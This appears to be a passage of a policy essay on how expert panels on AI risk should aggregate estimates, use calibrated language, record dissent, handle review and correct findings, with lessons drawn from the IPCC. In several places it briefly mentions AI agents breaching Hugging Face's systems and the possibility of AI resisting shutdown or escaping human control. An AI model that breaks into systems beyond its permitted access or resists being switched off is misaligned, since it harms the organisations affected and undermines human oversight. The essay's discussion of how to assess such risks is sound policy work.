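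*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety vocabulary. Field suggests that better explanations would help. That may be right, but it could also be that experts are unfamiliar with the vocabulary because they aren't worried and so have little reason to learn it.

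### Does short-term skill justify weight on distant risks?

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. This is plausible if both concern, say, cases of food poisoning in neighbouring provinces. It is much less plausible if the test questions are about next year's AI scores and the real question is whether people will lose control of AI by 2100. Skill can fail to carry over even when both tasks involve uncertainty about numbers. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which the experts who were better at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other.

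A panel also has almost nothing to score when experts forecast rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the first expert will have given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second an 80% chance. The ratio is only 1.25, so even after decades of waiting, the panel would have little evidence for favouring one expert over the other.

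A panel can split the claim into the chance that dangerously capable systems will exist by some date and the chance of catastrophe if they do. Skill at short-term forecasting can still earn an expert more weight on one of these parts.

| | Capable systems by the date | Catastrophe if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptic, after accepting the worried expert's view of progress | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

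Forecasts of AI progress resolve every few months, so a panel can test the experts on the first column. If the worried expert does much better there, the sceptic should move towards 80%. The gap then shrinks from a factor of 200 to a factor of 50. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the second column, on which neither expert has a track record. The panel would be wrong to give the worried expert extra weight there because of good forecasts about mathematics tests.

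The best argument on the other side comes from the forecasting contests of the Good Judgment Project. Its organisers chose a small group of superforecasters from thousands of volunteers, in effect giving 98% of the participants no weight, and the group continued to forecast well on a wide range of political questions. This suggests that some people have a general skill at handling uncertainty, which a panel should take into account. But those questions were about current events that forecasters could practise on and learn from. In the tournament on extinction risk, short-term accuracy was not linked to any particular view on extinction. That result is more relevant to AI, and it gives a panel no reason to favour either camp.

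Splitting a claim into steps creates its own problems. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates of each step from specialists. They also point out that the steps are often connected, so a panel can't always multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. For example, if AI improves very fast, there may also be less time to prepare, which would make catastrophe more likely once capable systems exist. The panel should therefore ask each expert how likely the second step is, assuming the first has happened in the way that expert expects.

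For disputed AI claims, a panel can use performance weights for quantities that resolve within a year or two, if it has at least 15 reasonably varied test questions. Equal weights are easier to defend for estimates of catastrophe. When the experts fall into two camps, as they did in the institute's studies, the panel should also follow the IPCC and show the camps separately, because averaging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, which neither camp believes.

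### Who gets into the pool

If every expert's judgement gets equal weight, the result depends largely on who is sampled. Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. With the same group averages, a sample split evenly between academics and safety researchers would average about 2.4, changing the overall result from mild agreement to disagreement.

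Field contacted 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship that Field belonged to. A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but people who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 30% of researchers are worried, and 20% of them reply, compared with 7.5% of the others. The overall response rate would then be about 11%, and the worried minority would make up 53% of the replies.

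A panel can reduce this problem by listing fields in advance, inviting a set number of people from each, and reporting how many declined. Bamber and colleagues, for example, reported that nine invitees did not take part, four because they could not attend and five because they did not wish to. For loss of control, the fields might include machine learning, computer security, the safety of other hazardous technologies and forecasting. The panel should also publish each profession's results separately.

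Some people would include experts with a conflict of interest but give them less weight. Cooke's scores can't be used to set the right discount, because a developer's engineer can answer 15 harmless test questions honestly, earn a high score, and then bias the one answer that matters to the company. A discount set any other way is a guess. If the expert who said 20% has a conflict, the arithmetic mean is 7.0% when that expert gets full weight, 4.4% at half weight and 0.55% at no weight. Whoever sets the discount after seeing the estimates can choose almost any mean in that range.

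Here too, a conflict of interest should change a person's role, and the panel should decide roles before it collects any numbers. The engineer can give an estimate with reasons, which the panel prints beside the pooled figure but does not include in it. Experts with a bias but no conflict of interest should stay in the pool with full weight, because removing them would move the result just as arbitrarily. The panel can then publish the average with each member left out in turn, so readers can see whether the finding depends on one person.

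## Stating confidence and recording dissent

Once a panel has pooled its members' estimates, or decided to keep them separate, it has to state its findings in words a minister can use. Most findings about AI come without a number, so the panel has to rely on terms such as "likely" or "some evidence", which people interpret very differently. The IPCC has the most detailed answer to this problem. In its 2007 assessment, each working group preferred its own scales, and the group that covers ways to cut emissions used no probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) then gave every author the same calibrated language, a fixed set of terms that each stand for a stated level of evidence, agreement or probability.

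### Confidence and likelihood

Authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they state a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", or a probability. If only one of these holds, they state a confidence level or probability when they can. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two grades.

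Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement improve, but no formula converts the grades for these two into a level of confidence, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of grades. Authors therefore have to write a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. An AI panel could adopt this requirement immediately, whatever words it chooses for its summary.

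Readers can easily mistake confidence for probability. If a panel has low confidence that AI agents will cause a major blackout by 2030, it has weak grounds for predicting one, but it may have equally weak grounds for predicting that there won't be one. A minister who reads "low confidence" as "unlikely" would be wrongly reassured. Partly for this reason, IPCC authors should use "low" and "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why.

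Probabilities have a separate scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They may give the probability of an event only if their confidence in the finding is high or very high. The table gives examples from AI of what authors can state, depending on what they know.

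| What the authors know | What they can state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | The grades for evidence and agreement | Whether future systems will resist being switched off |
| The direction of an effect, or its rough size | Confidence, if possible | Whether chatbots make novices better at laboratory work |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | How much faster programmers work with AI |
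| A probability, or a full set of them | The figures, with at least high confidence | How often one model refuses one kind of request |

Most claims about AI catastrophe belong in the first row, so a panel that followed these rules strictly would give a minister grades for evidence and agreement but no probability. That is honest, but it omits what the minister most wants to know. Mastrandrea and colleagues ease the problem by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, using numbers where possible. An AI panel could report "limited evidence, low agreement" as its finding and print its members' own estimates below, labelled as opinions.

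An expert body should give probabilities as figures, because a verbal scale is too coarse for very small chances. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance can both be called "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is a thousand times the second. Three experts who put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 20% could all sign a statement calling it "unlikely", and readers would not learn that they disagreed.

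The guidance also suggests that authors, like experts in the IDEA procedure, write down their own assessments before any discussion. It warns that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports. Both AI bodies publish regularly and share a leader, so they have particular reason to make some judgements afresh.

### How readers understand the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they had volunteers read sentences from the 2007 assessment and state the probability each one conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%. People typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Many misread the terms even when they could look up the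 official definitions. Readers did better when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term. In 2014 the team reported similar results from 24 countries.

Suppose a panel thinks a safeguard has a 95% chance of failing and a catastrophe has a 2% chance of following. It writes "very likely" and "very unlikely", and a minister reads these as 70% and 20%. The minister then thinks the failure is only three or four times as likely as the catastrophe, rather than almost 50 times, and may spend money on the wrong problem. Writing "very unlikely (about 2%)" would prevent most of this misunderstanding with no drawback.

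Experts don't always interpret confidence and likelihood terms the same way. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines and found that their interpretations only partly matched the guidance. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others did. An AI panel of lawyers, economists and computer scientists should expect similar differences, and could have all its members put numbers to the terms in a few sample sentences before drafting.

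Wording can also bias how people read a finding that includes a number. People find a 10% chance of dying more alarming than a 90% chance of surviving, so the IPCC should consider giving both. Developers will prefer to say that a safeguard blocks 98% of dangerous requests, while campaigners will prefer to say that it lets through one in 50. A panel can report both figures together.

### Do consensus bodies play down risk?

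Careful wording is little help if a group's judgements always lean the same way. In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to favour the less alarming of the estimates they could defend. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it largely to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism.

Sea level is the most cited example. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 cm by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but this range left out any further speeding up of the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because the IPCC thought scientists understood it too poorly to give a firm number. It disclosed the omission, adding that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the flow grew in step with warming, and that it could not rule out still larger values. Without these caveats, the worst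 case seemed milder than in 2001, and anyone who copied only the range missed them. By 2013 the IPCC felt able to include more of the ice flow, and the top of its range for the end of the century rose to 82 cm.

A demand for unanimity could lead a panel to understate a danger even if none of its members are afraid of sounding dramatic. If three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the strongest warning they can all sign is that the risk is at least 0.1%, and the strongest reassurance is that it is at most 20%. Unanimity weakens both statements, and the panel understates the danger only if it publishes the lower limit without the upper one.

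The evidence for a general lean is mixed. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that assessments have sometimes predicted too much change, though they found this less often. The same 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten were consistent with observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for differences in emissions and similar factors. They found no systematic lean either way.

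Even on sea level, the record is better than the 2007 case suggests. Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* that the IPCC's mid-1990s central projection was about 8 cm over 30 years, and that the sea rose about 9 cm. But the projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 cm. Expert bodies do seem to have understated the risk from ice sheets, where models left out processes that could only add to the rise, but they don't seem to understate risks in general.

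It is unclear whether AI experts tend to understate or overstate risks. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics, which fits the theory that experts shy away from dramatic conclusions. But experts who have spent years warning about a danger may overstate it, and many of them sit on AI panels. A panel should state what its headline range leaves out, in the same sentence as the range, and say whether including it would raise or lower the result. It shouldn't raise its estimates to correct for timidity that it only suspects.

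### How the four bodies handle a split

| Body | What counts as agreement | What happens to a remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors grade it as low, medium or high | Authors describe competing views that have significant scientific support |
| IARC | Broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity | The Chair may poll the group, which can mention a minority view |
| International AI Safety Report | The 2024 rules set no threshold | The Chair decides, and advisory panel members can have their views noted |
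| UN panel | "Broad consensus" | A disclaimer says that no member need endorse every point |

The IPCC's guidance adds a step to its older rule about competing views. Author teams should decide early which subjects call for describing a range of views and which call for a collective view, and they should agree on a fair process before a particular dispute arises. This is useful because choosing a procedure after people know who is losing an argument looks like taking sides.

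IARC treats each volume as the joint work of the whole group, with no individually signed sections. If consensus isn't apparent, the Chair may poll the members to see how opinion divides. IARC does not release drafts because, it says, they would misrepresent the consensus the group reached after a week of discussion. Members can therefore change their minds without embarrassment, but outsiders can't see whether anyone did, or why. The published rationale partly makes up for this, because it has to set out the main arguments that came up. Samet and colleagues explain that the group should also describe where it relied on expert judgement and on what basis.

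IARC defines consensus without setting a threshold or specifying how to report a minority view. The published summary on aspartame mentioned the minority view of the animal evidence, but a minority in a group of 25 experts can be anything from one person to 12. EFSA was more exact about glyphosate, reporting that one expert had dissented on the animal studies.

The UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report are good as written. Reports should state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why" they don't. The Chair and secretariat try to reach consensus among the advisers nominated by governments, and the Chair settles any remaining disagreements. Those advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

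The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

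Seoighe's notes concern tone and scope, and neither disputes a particular finding about what AI can do or how likely a harm is. The other 31 nominees added nothing, even though the contributors wrote in the same document that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) repeated that phrase, but neither it nor the 2026 edition had a section on differing views. The absence of an appendix doesn't prove that everyone was satisfied, since the rules also allowed footnotes. The rules applied only to the first two publications, so the nominees may not have had the same offer in 2026.

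The offer to record dissent also went to too few people, and perhaps to the wrong ones. Nominees can record a dissent, but the rules give no such right to the writers or the senior advisers, who include some of the people best placed to dispute a technical finding. A writer who thinks the Chair has the evidence on loss of control wrong can only argue, give in or resign.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its report describes uncertainties and gaps in the evidence, but where its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"), it doesn't identify any point on which they differ. Tucker and colleagues object that disagreement among 40 experts is normal, and that the panel has played it down instead of showing it. They want the panel to publish its threshold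 for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and adopt calibrated language.

Their objection is sound, because the disclaimer would be true in very different circumstances. Suppose a report has ten main findings and four of the 40 members reject each one. If a different four object each time, every member accepts nine of the ten findings, and the whole report has strong support. If the same four reject all ten, the panel contains a settled opposition whose reasons readers should hear. A minister can't tell from the disclaimer which of these happened. The panel had only about three months to produce its first report, which is some excuse, but a private vote on ten findings takes less than an hour.

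Tucker and colleagues also ask for records of the panel's deliberations. This seems less wise, since members who expect to be quoted may defend their first position to the end. The panel could get most of the benefit by publishing how many members accept, reject or feel unable to judge each main finding. Any member, including those who write the text, could attach a short signed note.

Interested parties can exploit recorded dissent. A company that can't win an argument inside the panel may still benefit if its employee files an objection, because it can then tell regulators that the experts are divided. A campaign group that dislikes a reassuring finding can do the same. Each dissenting note should therefore state the evidence behind it, what would change the member's mind, and any interest the member has in the finding. The majority can print a reply underneath. As with pooled estimates,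 the panel can print notes from members with a conflict of interest but should leave them out of the count.

### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report says that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes this passage as showing a lack of expert consensus.

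This is better than just "experts disagree", because it sets out three positions and a rough timeframe. But "some" could mean almost any number. The passage would be accurate if 90 of 100 experts found the idea implausible and five held each of the other views, or if 60 thought loss of control likely. Readers also cannot tell whether the people in each group study AI safety, build AI products or work on something else, or what evidence they rely on. A government might reasonably do nothing in one of these cases and act urgently in another.

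The same passage reports "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require. Bengio and colleagues said much the same in February 2026, a few months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach doesn't show that they were wrong, but statements of agreement about "current" systems need a date just as statements of disagreement do.

Vague reports of disagreement can create false balance by making a view with little support seem as well supported as one that most of the evidence favours. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was natural. An article could report its sources accurately and still mislead readers about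 the state of the science.

Reporting the vote count helps, but it may not be enough. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants were worse at telling questions with near agreement from those with a real split, even though they had seen the same counts. A panel that reports a 37-to-3 vote should therefore avoid giving each side equal space. It can put the minority's full argument in a note.

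A panel that is afraid of false balance can make the opposite mistake and hide a real split. If it writes "broad consensus" whether or not its members agree, readers can't learn from the phrase whether they do. Hiding dissent also makes the panel's real agreement less useful, because readers can take unanimity seriously only if they have seen the panel report a division when there was one.

How a panel should present a claim depends on the evidence for it. Repeated tests show that AI agents can now complete some long programming tasks, so a panel can state this as fact. No test comes close to settling whether people will lose control of AI this century, and serious researchers hold widely different views, so an accurate report gives several positions real space.

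### One sentence rewritten

In their summary of how AI will affect jobs, Bengio and colleagues write, "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". They add that some expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. In their chapter on the subject, they give the main reasons for the dispute but not how many economists are on each side. The fuller version below takes its reasons and research findings from the chapter, but the poll, its threshold and the answers about changing minds are invented.

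> In March 2026 we asked 60 labour economists whether AI will, by 2035, cut the share of working-age adults with jobs in rich countries by at least five percentage points. Thirty-six thought this unlikely (below 33%), 15 thought it likely (above 66%), and nine were in between. They differ mainly over whether AI will do nearly all paid tasks more cheaply than people, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. National studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment. Several other studies have found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Most of the 36 would reconsider if those losses spread to experienced workers. Most of the 15 would reconsider if employment held up in occupations where AI already does most of the tasks. (Medium evidence, low agreement.)

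The new version includes a claim that events can prove wrong, and it separates what researchers have measured from what they expect. It also shows that the two kinds of study are compatible, since young workers in a few occupations can lose out while total employment stays the same. The 36 and the 15 could accept every result in the paragraph and still disagree about what to expect in 2035.

It is also several times as long as the original, so a panel can't write every finding this way. The panel could do this for the five or ten disputes that matter most to governments and use the grades alone for the rest. In a one-page summary, the first two sentences would be enough.

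Recording what evidence would change each group's mind takes the most work, because the panel has to go back to the people it polled and ask. It also stays useful longest. A labour minister who reads the paragraph two years later can look up employment among experienced workers in the most exposed occupations and see which group of economists held the view that fits the figures better.

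## Review, government approval and correction

Even a carefully worded finding can be wrong, so a panel should show its draft to outsiders while it can still make changes. Commenters will include companies, campaigners and governments that would gain from softer or stronger wording. The panel needs their knowledge, and readers need to be able to see what they asked for. The IPCC has worked on this problem for decades and still published a well-known error.

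### How reviewers check an IPCC draft

IPCC authors first write a rough draft for other scientists inside the process, then a fuller one for outside experts. Under the IPCC's procedures, as governments amended them in 2011, these experts normally get eight weeks to comment. The authors then revise the text and send a second draft to experts and governments together, who get at least eight weeks to comment. Each government must return a single set of comments, so its energy and environment ministries have to settle their differences first. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it.

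Hicks and Ward (2013), in *The IPCC report-writing process*, give the figures for that year's report on the physical science of climate change.

| Draft | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| First draft for outside experts | 21,400 | 659 experts from 47 countries |
| Second draft | 31,422 | 800 experts from 46 countries, and 26 governments |
| Final draft of the summary | 1,855 | 32 governments |

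The total was 54,677 comments, or about 260 for each of the 209 lead authors. The next report on the same subject, in 2021, received 78,007.

Authors who receive that many comments may be tempted to skip the difficult ones, so each chapter has two to four review editors, who can't write or review the text they oversee. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise them on controversies, and send the governments a written report. They can't overrule the authors, who remain responsible for the final text. The 2013 report had 50 review editors, about one for every 1,100 comments.

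The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until the report is finished, then publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies. A reader who suspects that an oil-exporting country got a sentence softened can look up what its government asked for in writing and how the authors answered.

### The glacier error

The Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Many of them are far too thick to melt that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article.

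During review, the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, and another reviewer noticed that the next sentence still had glaciers covering 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. The authors kept the date anyway. Governments didn't catch the error during approval either, because they go through only the summary line by line and the date was in a chapter. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, almost three years after publication. Outsiders could trace what had gone wrong largely because the review comments were public.

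That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. According to Hicks and Ward, the review's 12 experts found that the IPCC did not always follow its own review rules and that review editors did not fully use their authority. The IPCC's management structure had also hardly changed, even though the number of relevant publications had risen from about 5,000 in 1991–1995 to about 19,000 in 2001–2005.

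The Council's best suggestion was to stop treating all comments alike. Review editors would pick out the most significant issues, and authors would answer those in detail. Other substantive comments would get a short reply, and spelling corrections would get none. An AI panel with a small staff should do the same, so that its authors have more time for serious objections, such as a claim that a safety test was invalid.

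Governments adopted most of the Council's recommendations in 2011. They set up an executive committee, limited the IPCC's top leaders to one term in the same post, and agreed on new conflict-of-interest rules and a procedure for correcting errors. They rejected a proposal for an executive director.

They also told authors that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. That rule alone wouldn't have kept the glacier date out, because the authors had cited WWF and the IPCC still allows reports from outside organisations. The requirement that authors check the quality of every source would have caught it. For an AI panel, this means tracing a striking number back to whoever first measured it, even when a respectable institute has repeated it.

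### What governments approve and what they remove

Governments "accept" the chapters of an IPCC report, which means they agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but do not debate each line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers, which means their representatives discuss and agree on every line. This takes several days, and authors are in the room to explain the science.

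Hicks and Ward say that the scientists can veto any change that doesn't represent the evidence. The written procedures require only that the lead authors be consulted so that the summary matches the report. In either case, the scientists can block a false sentence much more easily than they can stop governments from deleting an awkward finding, because what remains in the summary may still be accurate.

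In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the "Summary for Policymakers" of the IPCC's report on ways to cut emissions. Charts in the draft showed how emissions were growing in countries grouped by income. Some governments feared that these groups would influence countries' obligations under the climate agreement they were about to negotiate, and the charts were removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had also cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject, because each controversial passage made at least one of them uncomfortable. He suggested renaming the document the "Summary by Policymakers". The full chapters kept the missing material, but they run to well over a thousand pages, and few ministers will look for it there.

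Simple arithmetic shows why unanimous approval removes so much. Suppose 100 governments are in the room and each has a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Most objections lead to rewording rather than deletion, but a sentence that even a few governments object to is unlikely to be approved unchanged. Authors may also have to adjust the chapters afterwards to match the summary, and the procedures require them to list these changes.

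Government approval helps because governments then find it hard to disown the findings. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) points out that negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen the findings in an approved summary. A delegate who dislikes a finding has to explain why her own government agreed to it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add that working through the text together builds relationships among policymakers and makes them more willing to act. They also acknowledge that involving governments is slow and can dilute the findings, especially about uncertain futures.

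Government approval seems to have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for disputed claims about AI than for climate findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If every government had to agree on every line, either government could remove a sentence that embarrassed its companies. Governments would also gain less from approving the text, because no global treaty talks on AI rely on agreed findings as the climate talks do.

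### Who sees the drafts of the AI reports

Companies, civil society groups and government nominees review a draft of the International AI Safety Report, and the writers then use their comments "where appropriate".

This leaves the decision with the writers, as it should. But neither of the two full editions includes the comments or the writers' replies, so readers can't tell what "where appropriate" meant in practice. A company might have corrected a model's release date or talked the writers out of a criticism of its safety tests, and a campaign group might have persuaded them to strengthen a warning.

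Publishing the comments would take little work. If the 48 or so companies and civil society groups sent 20 substantive comments each, the record would have about 960 entries, less than 2% of what the IPCC handled for its 2013 report. Some companies might comment less frankly if they knew their comments would be published. The IPCC's delay in publishing comments helps, because nobody can use them to start a public fight while the report is still being written. The writers could black out trade secrets and anything that would help someone build a weapon, and state how many passages they removed.

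The UN panel worked faster and seems to have had less outside help. Its members prepared the July report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Their account of this process includes no outside review of a draft. The panel describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation would follow publication. Consulting afterward is defensible for a preliminary report that governments needed for a conference the same month, but it would be a poor regular practice.

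The panel's leaders must write its rules of procedure themselves, whereas member governments jointly decide the IPCC's rules. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke attributes this partly to a disagreement between developing countries, which wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, and richer countries, which strongly opposed any such influence. Oweke also notes that the panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

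The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". It is unclear from the announcement whether any outside scientist read the brief before publication, and neither the announcement nor the July report sets out rules for reviewing drafts.

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated the breach of Hugging Face's systems mainly as a failure of the AI model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. They argued that the brief pushed company liability aside and made corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery. The panel's announcement does call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", so the two sides differ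 mostly in emphasis, but that emphasis affects whether a government responds by funding research or by taking legal action. Even a three-week review could have brought out this objection before publication and allowed the panel to answer it in the text.

The IPCC's procedure for Technical Papers is quicker than its full procedure and would suit such briefs better. Experts and governments receive the draft at the same time and have at least four weeks to comment. Governments then have at least four more weeks to review the revised version. At least two review editors help the authors, and nobody approves the text line by line. However, a Technical Paper may use only material from earlier IPCC reports. An AI panel would have to drop that restriction because a brief on a new incident needs new evidence.

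### Proposals for involving governments and scientists

Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024, before the UN panel existed, that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two. Governments would help write a broad UN report on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, and approve it much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent host outside the UN. The candidate hosts were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations.

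The UN took a different approach. Governments now have two reports written by scientists, partly under the same leader, and neither goes through government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might water down the material on AI's risks and lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. Some critics think the panel gives too much attention to catastrophe, which suggests that the material on risks hasn't been watered down so far. It is too early to judge whether the panel lacks legitimacy.

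Pouget and colleagues also consider the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which resembles the AI panel more closely. Governments can supply data to the committee and comment on its drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards. Their worry about acceptance is fair, but it isn't evidence that government approval would make the findings more accurate.

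In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to give governments a say without letting any one of them block a report. A committee of experts would write the annual report and pass it to a council of 40 countries. Any country on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. A government that disliked a finding could therefore usually do no more than object publicly.

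The council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote. If all 40 countries voted, 14 could block publication of an already approved report, and they might use that threat to bargain over the wording. The proposal would be safer if the experts' text were published on a fixed date whatever the outcome, with the result of the vote printed on the cover. Trager also helped write the 2024 paper, so the two proposals are not fully independent in agreeing that governments need a formal role.

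Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, argues that the AI Safety Report collects evidence and records existing agreement, but that no institution tries to bring AI researchers to agreement. He would give this job to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had more than 16,000 participants in 2024. It could start with a year-round working group, a category for papers that survey scientists' views or examine conflicting evidence, and public debates with polls before and after the conference.

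One of his examples is how to decide which AI models a law should cover. A US executive order under President Biden set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers support such computing thresholds, others think they are a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside test results. Researchers could make progress on this at a conference, because it depends on technical facts that they know well.

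Bommasani answers the objection that the field is too divided by pointing out that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. He is less convincing on funding. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, but thinks it can handle this as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. A paper has only a few authors, so their colleagues can step aside, but a large share of attendees may work for companies that would have to pay for any safety tests the law required. An assessment panel could still use the conference's surveys as evidence if the organisers published the answers of industry and university researchers separately.

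### Correcting a mistake

Anyone can report an error to the IPCC's secretariat. The current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to investigate, and can close the case at this stage only if they all agree that no action is needed. If the chapter's main authors accept that they made a mistake, they write a correction, with outside help if necessary, and the IPCC posts it online. Staff can fix a typing error almost at once.

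A disputed error takes much longer. The leaders have two weeks to appoint a small group to examine it, and the group has two weeks to answer. If the authors' view can't be reconciled with the group's findings, the IPCC's chair has a month to appoint at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If these experts find an error, they have another month to propose what to do. This adds up to about three months, not counting steps without a deadline. If people still disagree, the chair signs a "Contested Erratum" to tell readers about the alleged error and explain that the IPCC can't settle it until a later assessment.

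The IPCC's correction procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to add new research or reargue a judgement. These limits keep out people who merely dislike a finding, and they suit climate science, where a sound finding usually stays sound for years. In AI, a finding can be correct when the panel publishes it and misleading a few months later. For example, the AI Safety Report stated in February that AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Later events didn't show that this was an error, so the IPCC's procedure would leave it unchanged. But a minister who reads the statement now should learn about the breach of Hugging Face's systems on the same page.

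An AI panel therefore needs one short procedure that can end in either a correction or an update. It could work as follows:

- Anyone can report a problem, and the panel lists the report publicly within a week, with the name of the person or organisation that sent it.
- A member who didn't write the finding and an expert from outside the panel examine it together within two weeks.
- If the finding was wrong when it came out, the panel prints a correction with the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
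- If the finding was right but events have overtaken it, the panel adds a dated note and keeps the original sentence.
- If the two examiners disagree, the panel marks the finding as disputed and gives both of their reasons.

The panel should also state in each notice whether the correction changes the summary. It should send the notice to every government that received the report, because many officials will have saved the first version and will not return to the website.

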